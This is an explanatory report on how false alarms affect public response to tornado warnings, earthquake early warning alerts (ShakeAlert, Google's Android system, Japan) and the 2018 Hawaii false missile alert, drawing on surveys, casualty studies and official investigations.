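Trainor and colleagues also asked respondents to describe a false alarm in their own words, and three coders sorted the answers into six groups.

| What respondents said a false alarm is | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good cause, through a mistake or dishonesty | 35.2% |
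| Could not say | 8.5% |
| A test or a malfunction, such as a siren that sounds by accident | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2.3% |

The first answer is closest to the official definition. More than a third of respondents meant something narrower and more serious, a warning that nobody should have issued. One complained that forecasters "lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about". Others were thinking of a storm spotter who honestly thought there was a tornado. People who use the term this way might not count a warning as false if radar showed strong rotation but no tornado formed.

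These definitions made no detectable difference to whether people took protective action. They do suggest that people care about who was to blame, but the public often has no way of knowing. According to Trainor and colleagues, in 2015 there was no official or informal system for telling people that a warning had been false or why.

### How could people respond to a ratio they don't perceive?

In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action but did not seem to know that they had more. Respondents rated how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, and 64.8% answered 1 or 2. The official false alarm ratio was over 50% in most of these areas. After adjusting for other factors, the county's ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict how much protective action they took.

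The ratings may be low partly because the question asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. With about 2,900 tornado warnings a year and roughly 3,100 counties in the United States, a typical county gets only one or two warnings a year. Even if all of them are false, someone could reasonably rate their frequency close to "never" on a ten-point scale. People who think of a false alarm as an unjustified warning would count even fewer. The timing probably lowered the ratings too, since at least 14 of the 17 events involved a real tornado, and many respondents had just seen what a tornado could do.

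People can also change how they respond to warnings without counting the false alarms. Someone who has gone to the basement three times for nothing may look out of the window first the fourth time, yet still tell a researcher that false alarms are rare. Students in laboratory experiments also adjusted to unreliable alarms, though they had far more practice than people get with tornado warnings.

False alarms may also affect residents indirectly, by changing what local officials and broadcasters do. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011) reports that emergency managers in and around Joplin used local reports and their own judgement to decide when to sound the sirens, rather than following every official warning. Some had adapted their systems partly to avoid tiring people with overlapping warnings. If officials in places with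 many false alarms sound the sirens less often, residents will hear fewer alerts and take less action, even if they have no opinion about the false alarm ratio. None of the surveys tested this.

The ratio also has little effect on what most households experience. Even when a tornado occurs, it passes over less than 1% of the warned area, according to The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)*. If one warning in four is followed by a tornado, a household in the warned area has less than a 1 in 400 chance of being hit. If half of all warnings were followed by a tornado, the chance would still be less than 1 in 200. Since nearly every warning ends without damage to the house in both cases, a change in the ratio would make much difference to people only if they learned from tornadoes that hit somewhere nearby, which they may see on the news. This is a reason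 to suspect that the ratio is partly a proxy for some other feature of a place.

### Why the studies disagree

Surveys usually record whether people took shelter, but survival may depend on when they did. In Joplin, where a tornado killed 159 people on May 22, 2011, the sirens first sounded at 5:11 p.m., and the weather service issued a warning that covered the city at 5:17. The tornado touched down southwest of the city at about 5:34. The weather service's team analysed interviews with 54 residents and found that most had not gone to shelter at the first alert but had waited until something confirmed the danger, such as the sight of the tornado, live pictures on television or a second round of sirens at 5:38.

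One man heard the first siren, learned from a television warning that the danger was seven miles to the north, and went out to the porch with his family to smoke a cigar. They reached the top of the basement stairs just as the tornado destroyed their home. He could truthfully say in a survey that he had taken protective action, but his delay could easily have added to the casualty count. If false alarms mainly make people slower to take shelter, the effect could show up in casualty studies but not in surveys.

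The Joplin interviews are weaker evidence about why people waited. Most residents said they had become used to the sirens, and one remarked that "all sirens mean is there is a little more water in the gutter". But the city sounded its sirens for thunderstorm winds above 75 miles per hour as well as for tornadoes, so some of what residents described may have been fatigue from correct alerts about lesser dangers rather than a cry-wolf effect. For the same reason, the official ratio, which counts only tornado warnings, is a poor guide to how many apparently needless alerts people in Joplin had heard. The interviews also took place two weeks after the disaster, when people may have been looking for reasons for their delay. The weather service acknowledged in its report that reducing false alarms might not change behaviour much.

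A survey can also miss a real effect if the counties it compares have similar false alarm ratios. Suppose half of people normally take any protective action, and the ratio affects that share as much as Trainor and colleagues estimated. A 5-point difference in the ratio would then reduce the share from 50% to about 47.5%. A simple comparison would need around 6,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, which is more than Lim and colleagues had in all four surveys combined. With a 20-point difference, about 400 people in each group would be enough. The strength of the surveys' evidence therefore depends on how much the ratio varied between southeastern counties.

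The strength of local tornadoes complicates both surveys and studies of casualty records. In Cho and Kurdzo's data, forecasters issued warnings for 67% of EF0 tornadoes, the weakest category, compared with 95% of those rated EF3 and all 19 rated EF5. Weak tornadoes are harder to predict and to confirm, so areas where most tornadoes are weak may have higher false alarm ratios. People there also have less to fear. If they shelter less often for that reason, researchers who survey them without accounting for tornado strength will wrongly attribute the difference to false alarms. In casualty records, weaker tornadoes would hide a cry-wolf effect because they hurt fewer people. Cho and Kurdzo avoid much of this problem by including each tornado's energy in their equation.

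In thinly populated areas, unseen tornadoes inflate the recorded false alarm ratios. Mobile homes are also more common in rural areas, and their residents die in tornadoes at higher rates than people in permanent houses (Liu, Egnoto and Lim, 2019, *How Mobile Home Residents Understand and Respond to Tornado Warnings*). A rural county could therefore have a high ratio and many casualties for reasons unrelated to trust. Cho and Kurdzo allow for the share of people in mobile homes, but not for the distance to a shelter or a hospital.

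The casualty studies deserve more weight than the surveys that found no effect, because they agree across two separate sets of tornadoes and a survey can easily miss a modest effect. The effect is probably modest, at about 6% more casualties when the false alarm ratio is 10 percentage points higher. Some of that increase may come from night-time storms, rural isolation or other factors that no study has fully separated from false alarms. Trainor and colleagues recommend following people over time, before and after warnings. Such a study could compare how the same household responds after a false alarm and after a real tornado, which would remove most of the differences between places.

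### What else affects whether people shelter

Many people look for confirmation before they shelter, even if they don't distrust the warning. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates at a university in Nebraska and found that students commonly confirmed the risk before sheltering, and that some chose never to shelter during a warning. Local myths had led students to believe that the city was at less risk than the surrounding countryside. Some people in Joplin similarly spoke of a "protective bubble" around their city.

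International students were more likely than American students to seek shelter at first, although they had more trouble reading warning maps and choosing the safest action. Their greater readiness to shelter could be a cry-wolf effect, since many of them had probably heard fewer false alarms. It could also be because they had spent less time absorbing local myths, or because people who are unsure what a warning means may simply follow it.

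Demuth and colleagues looked for complacency among people who had been in serious danger. On January 22, 2017, two EF3 tornadoes struck southern Georgia about 12 hours apart and killed 16 people. The local weather service office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day, so residents could have grown tired of them. But all but one of the 23 survivors interviewed had followed the threat and tried to respond to it. They had checked radar images on their phones, got out of bed and put on their shoes, called relatives or left for a sturdier building.

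The exception was a man the researchers call Frank. He had received many tornado warnings before, but the tornadoes had "always gone around us". He stayed in his recliner when his wife asked him to join her in the hallway, and the tornado killed his next-door neighbour. He said he would listen next time. Frank's reasoning is close to what the cry-wolf effect predicts, but Demuth and colleagues call it optimism bias, because he believed there was a tornado but didn't think it would hit him. We can't tell from the interviews how common his attitude is, because the researchers spoke only to survivors, and people who died may have responded differently. Forecasters had also predicted both storms unusually clearly, days in advance.

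The wording of a warning can also matter. A woman the researchers call Donna had decided to stay in her mobile home in Albany, one of the places hit, and was cooking Sunday dinner. Then a television meteorologist told people in the city's mobile home parks to get to safety within the hour and said that the tornado would hit, not that it might. She turned off the oven, phoned a friend who had a brick house in another county, and urged her neighbours to leave too.

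Milder messages may have much less effect. In August 2023 an EF2 tornado struck near Knoxville, Tennessee, without a tornado warning. Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026), in *Tornadoes Without Warning*, surveyed 287 local residents and found signs that a "tornado possible" label on thunderstorm warnings did little to make people expect a tornado. Most respondents were women recruited through Facebook and flyers, so the result may not hold for the whole county. But it suggests that if forecasters replaced doubtful tornado warnings with a softer message, people would not prepare in the same way.

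Some people believe a warning but have nowhere safe to go. Of the 16 people killed in Georgia, 11 were in two mobile home parks without storm shelters. One couple who sheltered in a closet told Demuth and colleagues that the only stronger building they could think of was a Walmart some distance away. A study the researchers cite found that people in mobile homes in Alabama need five to ten minutes longer to reach a community shelter than people in permanent homes. Tornado warnings gave an average of 12.5 minutes' notice between October 2007 and April 2011, according to the weather service's Joplin report.

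## How do earthquake early warnings handle false alarms, and how do people react?

Designers of earthquake early warning systems accept many unnecessary alerts, because waiting for better evidence uses up the few seconds in which a warning can help. On the US West Coast, most people say they would still want alerts even if some were false. In Japan, which has had public warnings since 2007, most people don't take cover even when the warning is correct, though false alarms may not be the reason.

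### From the first wave to the alert

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) explains that such a system does not predict earthquakes. It detects one that has already begun and warns people before the shaking reaches them:

1. A fault slips and sends out two main kinds of wave. P-waves travel at about 6 kilometres a second and do little damage. S-waves shake the ground harder but travel at only about 3.5 kilometres a second.
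2. Sensors near the fault detect the P-waves.
3. Computers use the first few seconds of data to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude.
4. A formula based on past earthquakes converts these into the shaking expected at each distance.
5. The system sends an alert to phones wherever the expected shaking is above the alert threshold. The signal travels far faster than the waves.
6. As more data come in, the system revises its estimates and may alert a wider area.

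If an alert goes out six seconds after the fault slips, the S-waves have already travelled about 21 kilometres. People within that distance, where the shaking is usually worst, get no warning. Someone 70 kilometres away gets about 14 seconds.

Saunders and Wald (2025), in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance using “Did You Feel It?”*, compared ShakeAlert's records for six California earthquakes with reports from people who had been in them. Many people reported less warning than the records implied, a late alert, or no alert. Saunders and Wald concluded that delivery to phones causes substantial and highly variable delays.

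Scientists and emergency managers don't have time to approve an earthquake alert before it goes out, according to *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019). The system has to rely on rules that its designers chose in advance, whereas a tornado forecaster can look at the radar again.

### What waiting costs

An earthquake becomes large only if the fault keeps breaking, so in its first few seconds a large earthquake looks just like a small one. When the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the warning system's first estimate, 5.4 seconds after a station detected the earthquake, was magnitude 4.3.

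Waiting until the system expects strong shaking shortens the warning. USGS illustrates this with an imaginary magnitude 8 earthquake that starts on the northern San Andreas fault and breaks southwards towards San Francisco. Moderate damage begins when shaking reaches about 20% of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. This is level VII on the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale, which rates shaking at a given place. A San Francisco resident who asked for alerts only at that level would get 8 seconds of warning. A resident who asked for alerts at light shaking (2% of *g*, or level IV) could get 48 seconds. The second alert would go out while the earthquake was still at magnitude 7, before anyone could know that it would reach 8.

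A high threshold therefore does more harm for earthquakes than for tornadoes, because it makes some correct alerts late as well as causing more missed events. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, a 2025 simulation of the earthquakes that devastated southern Türkiye in February 2023, supports using low thresholds. One of ShakeAlert's algorithms initially estimated both main earthquakes at about magnitude 7, although the larger was a 7.8. With alert thresholds set at shaking level III or IV, places where the shaking reached levels VI to VIII would still have had up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning.

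Early estimates can also be too high. On May 27, 2026, a magnitude 3.0 earthquake occurred north of Ridgecrest, California. According to a summary from ShakeAlert (2026), the first estimate came after 3.4 seconds, put the magnitude at 3.8 and placed the earthquake almost 12 kilometres from its actual location. By 10.5 seconds, the estimated magnitude was 3.1 and the location error was less than 3 kilometres. In the seven seconds between those estimates, the S-waves would have travelled another 25 kilometres.

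### Why a perfect system would still miss most damaging earthquakes

Minson and colleagues found that alerts would often be wrong even if a system knew an earthquake's final size and location the moment it began, which no real system can. This is because two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance can shake the ground very differently. The actual shaking typically differs from the best estimate by a factor of about two in either direction.

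They simulated earthquakes for four Californian cities, using a catalogue of 40 million ruptures over 480,000 years, and for a generic place surrounded by 10 million randomly located earthquakes. The system sent an alert if the expected shaking was strong enough to cause the user damage. They left out cases where the system was right not to send an alert, because the number of small, distant earthquakes in a simulation is arbitrary. Among the rest, missed events were the most common outcome in almost every case. Correct alerts were about as common as misses when damage began at 2% of *g*. When damage began at 20%, misses made up 63% of the outcomes at the generic place and correct alerts 25%.

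The reason is that small earthquakes are so common. Earthquakes one magnitude smaller are about ten times as frequent but shake the ground half as much. Many earthquakes are therefore always expected to fall slightly below the alert threshold, and a few of them will shake the ground much more than expected. Of the 10 million random earthquakes, only about 5,100 were strong or close enough to set off an alert at 20% of *g*, and about 3,500 of those alerts were correct. Fewer than one in a thousand of the other earthquakes caused damaging shaking, but that was still roughly 9,000 missed events.

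A user can catch more damaging earthquakes by asking for an alert when damage is possible but unlikely. Minson and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of preventable losses that the alerts would save, after subtracting the cost of acting on them. Their formula is equivalent to:

share of losses saved = probability of detection × [1 − cost-loss ratio ÷ (1 − false alarm ratio)]

The table applies it to users who suffer damage when shaking reaches 20% of *g*. The first has a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, so acting costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. The second has a ratio of 0.2, like the paper's imaginary printing works, which can stop its presses for $200 to avoid a $1,000 jam.

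| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Losses saved, ratio 0.01 | Losses saved, ratio 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The first user benefits most from the lowest alert threshold, even though nearly four in five of the resulting alerts are false. The printing works would lose almost all the benefit at that threshold, because false alarms would keep stopping the presses. Some users gain little at any threshold. Minson and colleagues doubt that the alerts would suit nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

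Most of the public are like the first user. The recommended action is to drop to the floor, get under a table and hold on to it, which takes a few seconds and could prevent a serious injury. Minson and colleagues call this "essentially free" and suggest that false alerts might serve as drills.

This strategy depends on people responding to every alert. The formula has no term for credibility, so its result doesn't change with the number of false alarms a person has already heard. If a low threshold led half of users to stop responding, they would again suffer the losses that responding had prevented, and the advantage over a higher threshold could disappear. The simulation also can't show how people would react to a false alert, which depends partly on whether they feel any shaking.

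### Where ShakeAlert sets its thresholds

Many of the alerts that Minson and colleagues count as false would be followed by shaking too weak to do damage. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, call such alerts "precautionary". They tested different thresholds on 143 past earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3, using maps of the shaking people experienced.

They found that to warn everyone who will experience a certain level of shaking, the system must also alert places where it expects somewhat less. Otherwise the alert area will be too small, even when the magnitude and location are right. With the best thresholds in their analysis, the system alerted as many of the intended people as possible, and most precautionary alerts went to places where people would probably still feel something. These thresholds also gave the longest warnings.

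ShakeAlert's public thresholds are well below the level at which damage begins. It sends Wireless Emergency Alerts when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0, and only to places where the predicted shaking is level IV or higher. Phone apps and Google's Android system use lower thresholds of magnitude 4.5 and level III (weak shaking), according to Bostrom, McBride and colleagues (2022) in *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast*.

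Japan sets its threshold higher. It issues a public warning when it expects shaking somewhere to reach at least "5 lower" on its own intensity scale, which runs from 0 to 7. The warning then goes to every area where it expects at least 4 (Ohara and Tanaka, 2016, *Study on Annual Change of People's Awareness to Earthquake Early Warning*). Like ShakeAlert's rules, this deliberately includes people who are unlikely to suffer damage.

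### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

Shortly after 8 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that phones sounded the alert in the San Francisco Bay Area, around Sacramento and in eastern California.

In *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, published in January 2026, USGS traced the alert to five stations near the California-Nevada border. Faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centres produced false readings from three of them. The fourth had a broken seismometer. The fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to cause concern. Together the readings looked like a single earthquake, and software safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

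Robert de Groot, ShakeAlert's operations team lead, called the alert the "very first" false alert that was false "through and through", according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. He said that in earlier cases the system had alerted too many people. But in May 2020 ShakeAlert had warned residents of Ridgecrest of an earthquake that didn't happen, and Nolan (2023), in *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm*, described that alert as the first of its kind in the United States.

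The Nevada alert was therefore not ShakeAlert's first false alarm. The Ridgecrest alert came from a system test message with the wrong location, according to Insurance Journal's *California Earthquake False Alarm Offers a Lesson for Crisis Communicators* (2023). De Groot's claim makes sense if it refers to cause, since the Nevada alert seems to be the first in which signals from field stations led ShakeAlert to detect an earthquake that had not happened.

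Both were accidental activations, caused by equipment or human error. Better handling of test messages would have prevented the Ridgecrest alert without delaying any real warning. Preventing an alert like the Nevada one is less simple, because one protection against bad readings is to wait for more stations to agree, which takes time. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning* says that noise from accidents, lightning or device failure can cause false warnings when the system uses data from a single seismograph. Relying on one station gives the earliest warning but leaves no other reading to check it against. USGS says it is changing how its software handles false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

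Such errors are rare. After the Nevada alert, the developers of MyShake, a phone app that delivers ShakeAlert warnings, said the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. One or two false alerts alongside those would give a false alarm ratio of about 1%. This isn't really comparable with the roughly 70% for tornado warnings, because ShakeAlert counts an alert as real if there was an earthquake, even if many recipients felt nothing.

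An agency's follow-up message can add to the confusion after a false alarm. The one in Ridgecrest said that USGS had cancelled the alert and was investigating, and added, "If you protected yourself, well done." Jeannette Sutton and her colleagues interviewed 40 residents. Many had sheltered for a long time and remained confused even after the second message, Nolan reports. Some didn't know whether "cancelled" referred to the message or to the earthquake, and many disliked the compliment. They wanted to know whether they were safe. Strong earthquakes had struck the town only ten months earlier, so the false alert was far harder on some people than a few seconds under a table.

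Clear follow-up messages may help. In *Are we safe yet?*, an online experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, people read about an emergency alert for an earthquake, a bomb threat or a wildfire. Those who also saw a follow-up message reported less fear and anger and rated the agency as more credible than those who didn't. Because the emergencies were imaginary, the experiment is better evidence about how to word a message than about how much trust a message would restore in a real emergency.

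### Google's network of phones

Google runs a much larger system that uses Android phones as sensors. The accelerometer that a phone uses to rotate its screen can also detect shaking. If a phone is plugged in and lying still when it detects a sudden movement, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers, which look for a pattern across many phones. One phone falling off a table should not set off an alert, but anything that shakes many phones at once might.

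The system covered 98 countries by the end of 2023 and had sent 790 million alerts for more than 2,000 earthquakes by July 2025, according to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025). It sends two kinds of alert for earthquakes with an estimated magnitude of 4.5 or more. "Be Aware", for weak or light shaking, is an ordinary notification. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and makes a loud noise even if the owner has silenced the phone.

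Google counted three false alerts among the 1,279 events for which it had sent alerts up to March 2024, a false alarm ratio of about 0.2%. A more public failure came in February 2025, when Google's system warned people in Brazil of an earthquake that had not happened, and Google switched off its alerts there. The opposite error did more harm in February 2023, when the system badly underestimated the magnitude of the earthquakes in Türkiye and very few of the people in danger received the louder alert.

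People who receive an alert but feel no shaking may consider it false, even if there was a real earthquake somewhere. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of people who gave feedback on an alert had felt shaking, and about 15% had not. Google's ratio of 0.2% is based on events rather than people, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15%.

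In a survey attached to Google's earthquake alerts, 85% of the more than 1.5 million people who answered found the alerts "very helpful", Stogaitis reports. The share was only slightly lower, at 79%, among those who had felt no shaking and so might have thought the alert unnecessary. But people chose whether to answer, and anyone who had already turned the alerts off could not.

#### The Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake

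On April 23, 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, about 75 kilometres from Istanbul. Google alerted more than 16 million phones. In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), nearly all of whom work for Google, examined how well the alert system did.

The phone network detected the earthquake 5.3 seconds after it began, before the conventional stations did, because so many phones were along the coast. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that 90% of people in the area with at least weak shaking lived where a timely alert was available, and that the median warning was 56 seconds. About 1% of the alerts were false by this measure. Istanbul had about 5 seconds of warning.

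The louder "Take Action" alert almost completely failed. About 8 million people experienced moderate shaking or worse, but the alert covered only about 1% of them, and it reached their locations 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking did. The system's final magnitude estimate of 6.04 was slightly too low, which made the area for the louder alert too small, much as Saunders and colleagues' analysis would predict for a threshold set at the target level. Most of the 8 million had already received the milder notification. The earthquake struck just before one in the afternoon, and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the milder alert would not have woken most people at night.

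The low false alarm ratio is therefore a poor summary of how the system performed. It describes the alert for weak shaking, which was accurate, but the system almost always failed to warn of dangerous shaking.

About 67,000 people, using 0.4% of the phones alerted, answered the survey that came with the alerts, and 92% of them rated the alert as useful. People who had felt no shaking were more likely than others to say they would trust the system less in future, but even in this group 398 said so, compared with 1,022 who said the alert hadn't affected their trust. Late alerts seem to have damaged trust more, since most of those who lost trust had received the alert after the shaking. If so, raising the alert threshold to protect credibility could reduce it by making more alerts late.

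### What people say they would tolerate

Bostrom and colleagues surveyed more than 3,200 adults in California, Oregon and Washington in February 2021. Majorities in all three states said they would still want earthquake alerts if the system sometimes gave false ones. Even more would accept a system that sometimes missed an earthquake. In most groups, about a quarter of people didn't know.

About 24% of respondents expected to be annoyed by a false alert, compared with 32% for a missed one. More than 40% would want to know immediately what had happened. Alerts for weak or mild shaking seemed useful to 62%, so many people would welcome a threshold as low as those seismologists recommend.

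But most of these people had never had the experience they were describing. ShakeAlert was not yet available to the public across Oregon and Washington, and only a quarter of Californians had heard of it. Almost half also said they would need more than 30 seconds to respond, which is longer than most alerts can give people near the epicentre. People who would accept false alarms in return for 30 seconds' warning may be less tolerant of them if they get only five.

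Tolerance may also fall with experience. In Japan and New Zealand, where strong earthquakes are more common, surveys have found that people prefer alerts only for stronger shaking. Bostrom and colleagues expect interest in low thresholds to decline on the West Coast too as people receive more alerts. A comparison between countries can't show that experience causes the difference, but it is a reason not to assume the tolerance found in 2021 will last.

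Japan has had far more false alarms. Its system issued only 17 public warnings in the 41 months before the Tohoku earthquake. Afterward, aftershocks often struck several at once and far apart, and the software sometimes combined them into one large earthquake. From March to December 2011, the system issued 27 warnings that forecast shaking of at least intensity 5-lower when the actual shaking did not exceed intensity 3 anywhere. In the first 19 days, it issued 45 warnings, including 11 for which no station recorded more than intensity 2.

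These false alarms severely tested public patience, but opinion of the system held up well. Bostrom and colleagues cite later surveys in which most people in Japan still called it useful, and in one of them only 5% wanted no alerts at all. The system had also warned of many real earthquakes in those months, which may have protected its reputation. False alarms continued after the aftershocks. On January 5, 2018, commuters across Tokyo received phone alerts about a strong earthquake that never reached the city. The South China Morning Post's *Japan's much vaunted J-Alert warning system running up against its limitations* used the incident to illustrate the system's problems.

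### What people do when the alert sounds

Surveys of behaviour are less encouraging than surveys of opinion. A 2019 study by Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues found that few people in Japan protected themselves after an alert. *Effects of Disaster Literacy Factors on People's Reaction* (Ohtomo, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) reports that many did nothing, waited for the shaking or looked for more information.

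Nakayachi and two colleagues later surveyed people after alerts for real earthquakes in Chiba in 2021 and Ishikawa in 2023, asking what they did first and what they did next. Doshisha University's *Improving the Effectiveness of Earthquake Early Warning Systems* (2024) summarises the results. The table shows them alongside results from two other surveys.

| Alert | People surveyed | Protective action |
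|---|---|---|
| Chiba, 2021 | 3,000 | 7% as their first action, 10% as their second |
| Ishikawa, 2023 | 1,000 | Under 10% immediately |
| Several earthquakes in Japan, surveyed in 2022 | 491 | 35% at some point, including those who were about to act |
| Marmara Ereğlisi, 2025 | About 67,000 | 21% of the answers given |

Ohtomo and colleagues let people choose several answers and counted anyone who chose a protective one, which partly explains why their 35% is higher than the other Japanese figures. Respondents were also recalling past earthquakes, and some may have remembered reacting faster than they did. Mousavi and colleagues report a higher total of 46% for "active" responses in Türkiye, but more than half of those responses consisted of sharing the alert with other people.

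Phones may be part of the reason few people protect themselves right away. In Chiba, 829 people looked at the screen first, and only 51 of them protected themselves next. Checking makes sense when a tornado is ten minutes away, but after an earthquake alert it can take up all the time before the shaking starts.

These surveys do not show a cry-wolf effect, because they covered alerts for real earthquakes and did not compare people who had received many false alerts with people who had received few. People often fail to take cover even when they can feel an earthquake. In the survey by Bostrom and colleagues, only 13% of those whose most recent earthquake had involved strong or violent shaking said they had dropped, covered and held on. Ohtomo and colleagues found that people were more likely to protect themselves if they expected a major earthquake, had prepared for disasters at home, or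 had been through a disaster or had relatives who had. False alarms could still have weakened the response in Japan, but researchers would need people's alert histories to find out.

### Are earthquake alerts easier to forgive than tornado warnings?

People may well forgive a false earthquake alert more easily than a false tornado warning, mainly because responding takes so little time and effort. Sheltering from a tornado can mean half an hour in a basement or a drive to a sturdier building. Responding to an earthquake alert means a few seconds on the floor, and people usually find out within a minute or two whether the shaking is coming.

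Many unnecessary earthquake alerts also come with a light tremor, which shows people that the system detected something real. By contrast, a tornado that passes five miles away may leave no sign that a household would notice. In Türkiye, people who had felt even weak shaking were less likely than expected to lose trust in the alerts. Earthquake alerts are also rare in most places, so people have little chance to tire of them. Parts of Oregon and Washington may go years without one.

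False alarms do little harm on average, but they affect some people much more. An alert can wake a family at three in the morning or frighten someone who has recently lived through a bad earthquake. It can also lead people to do something dangerous, such as running down a staircase. At least 359 people were injured in Istanbul on the day of the Marmara earthquake, mostly because of panic rather than collapsing buildings. Nobody has established how many of them were reacting to an alert and how many to the shaking.

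Opinion surveys can't show how much false alarms matter, because a person can call an alert useful and still ignore the next one. System operators could get better evidence by checking whether people who receive a false alert are more likely to turn off alerts in the following weeks than people nearby who didn't receive it. They could also ask both groups what they did during the next real earthquake.

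## What happened after the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018?

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried this message: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent the alert by mistake during an exercise, and took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Anxious language on Twitter stayed above its usual level for days, and some people said they no longer trusted the agency. But the main studies recorded feelings, words and intentions, so they don't show whether the mistake made anyone slower to respond to a real warning.

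### How a drill became a real alert

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, sent investigators to Honolulu. Their *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (FCC, 2018) attributes the false alert to a combination of human error and inadequate safeguards. Wiley (2018), one of the commission's lawyers, had already given a preliminary account of the sequence of events in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

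The night shift had run a missile drill early that morning without trouble. Its supervisor decided to repeat the drill, unannounced, during the 8:00 shift change, to give the day shift practice at a time when a real attack would be hard to respond to. The day supervisor heard about the plan only minutes beforehand and thought that the outgoing night staff would do the drill, so nobody was supervising the day shift's warning officers when the drill began.

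At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned those officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile, and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, contrary to the agency's procedures, the recording included the sentence "This is not a drill" from the script for a real alert. Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later said he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together, then clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt.

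| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, the first sign to staff that the alert has reached the public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The director tells Pacific Command, which already knows that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further transmission but tells nobody that it was false |
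| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no missile threat |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having been unable to do so earlier because he did not know his Twitter password |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send an official correction |
| 8:30 | They call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and agree within 45 seconds on the type of message |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and writes the correction |
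| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, corrected the alert before the agency did. She checked with the Hawaii National Guard and tweeted at 8:19 that it was a false alarm, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

### The story of the wrong button

Emergency officials at first said that someone had pushed the wrong button, according to Firstpost's *Japan broadcaster NHK apologises after mistakenly flashing North Korea missile alert*. This was misleading, because the officer had meant to send a real alert. He said he had been "100 percent sure" that the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

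Wiley was cautious about this explanation in January because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC and investigators had only his written statement. But the officer had correctly remembered a sentence that should not have been in the recording, which supports his account. By April the FCC had accepted that he believed the threat was real. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by the state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), also records colleagues' complaints that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

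A clearer screen might have prevented the alert if the officer had clicked on the wrong line of a menu, but an officer who believes that a missile is coming will answer "yes" to any confirmation question, however clear the wording. The agency's software was still poor. Staff used the same login for tests and live alerts, and the confirmation question was identical for both.

The agency did not require a second person to approve a missile alert. Nicole McGinnis, a senior FCC official, told a Senate committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented this one, because nobody else on duty thought the threat was real (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). Requiring a second approval is less reliable if both people depend on the same misleading information, since a colleague who had also missed the word "exercise" would have approved the alert.

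### Why the correction took so long

The agency had practised sending missile alerts much more than withdrawing them. Oliveira counted 26 earlier run-throughs of its missile checklist, but the drill stopped after the seventh of 20 steps. The steps for ending an alert came last, and they covered updating the agency's leaders but not the public. Part of the agency had already identified the need for an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if staff had prepared one in the previous two months.

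State leaders had broken their own protocols by starting the drills without a plan for cancelling an alert, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul* (2018). The agency had also replaced its alert software in mid-December, and many staff thought their training on the new program was inadequate.

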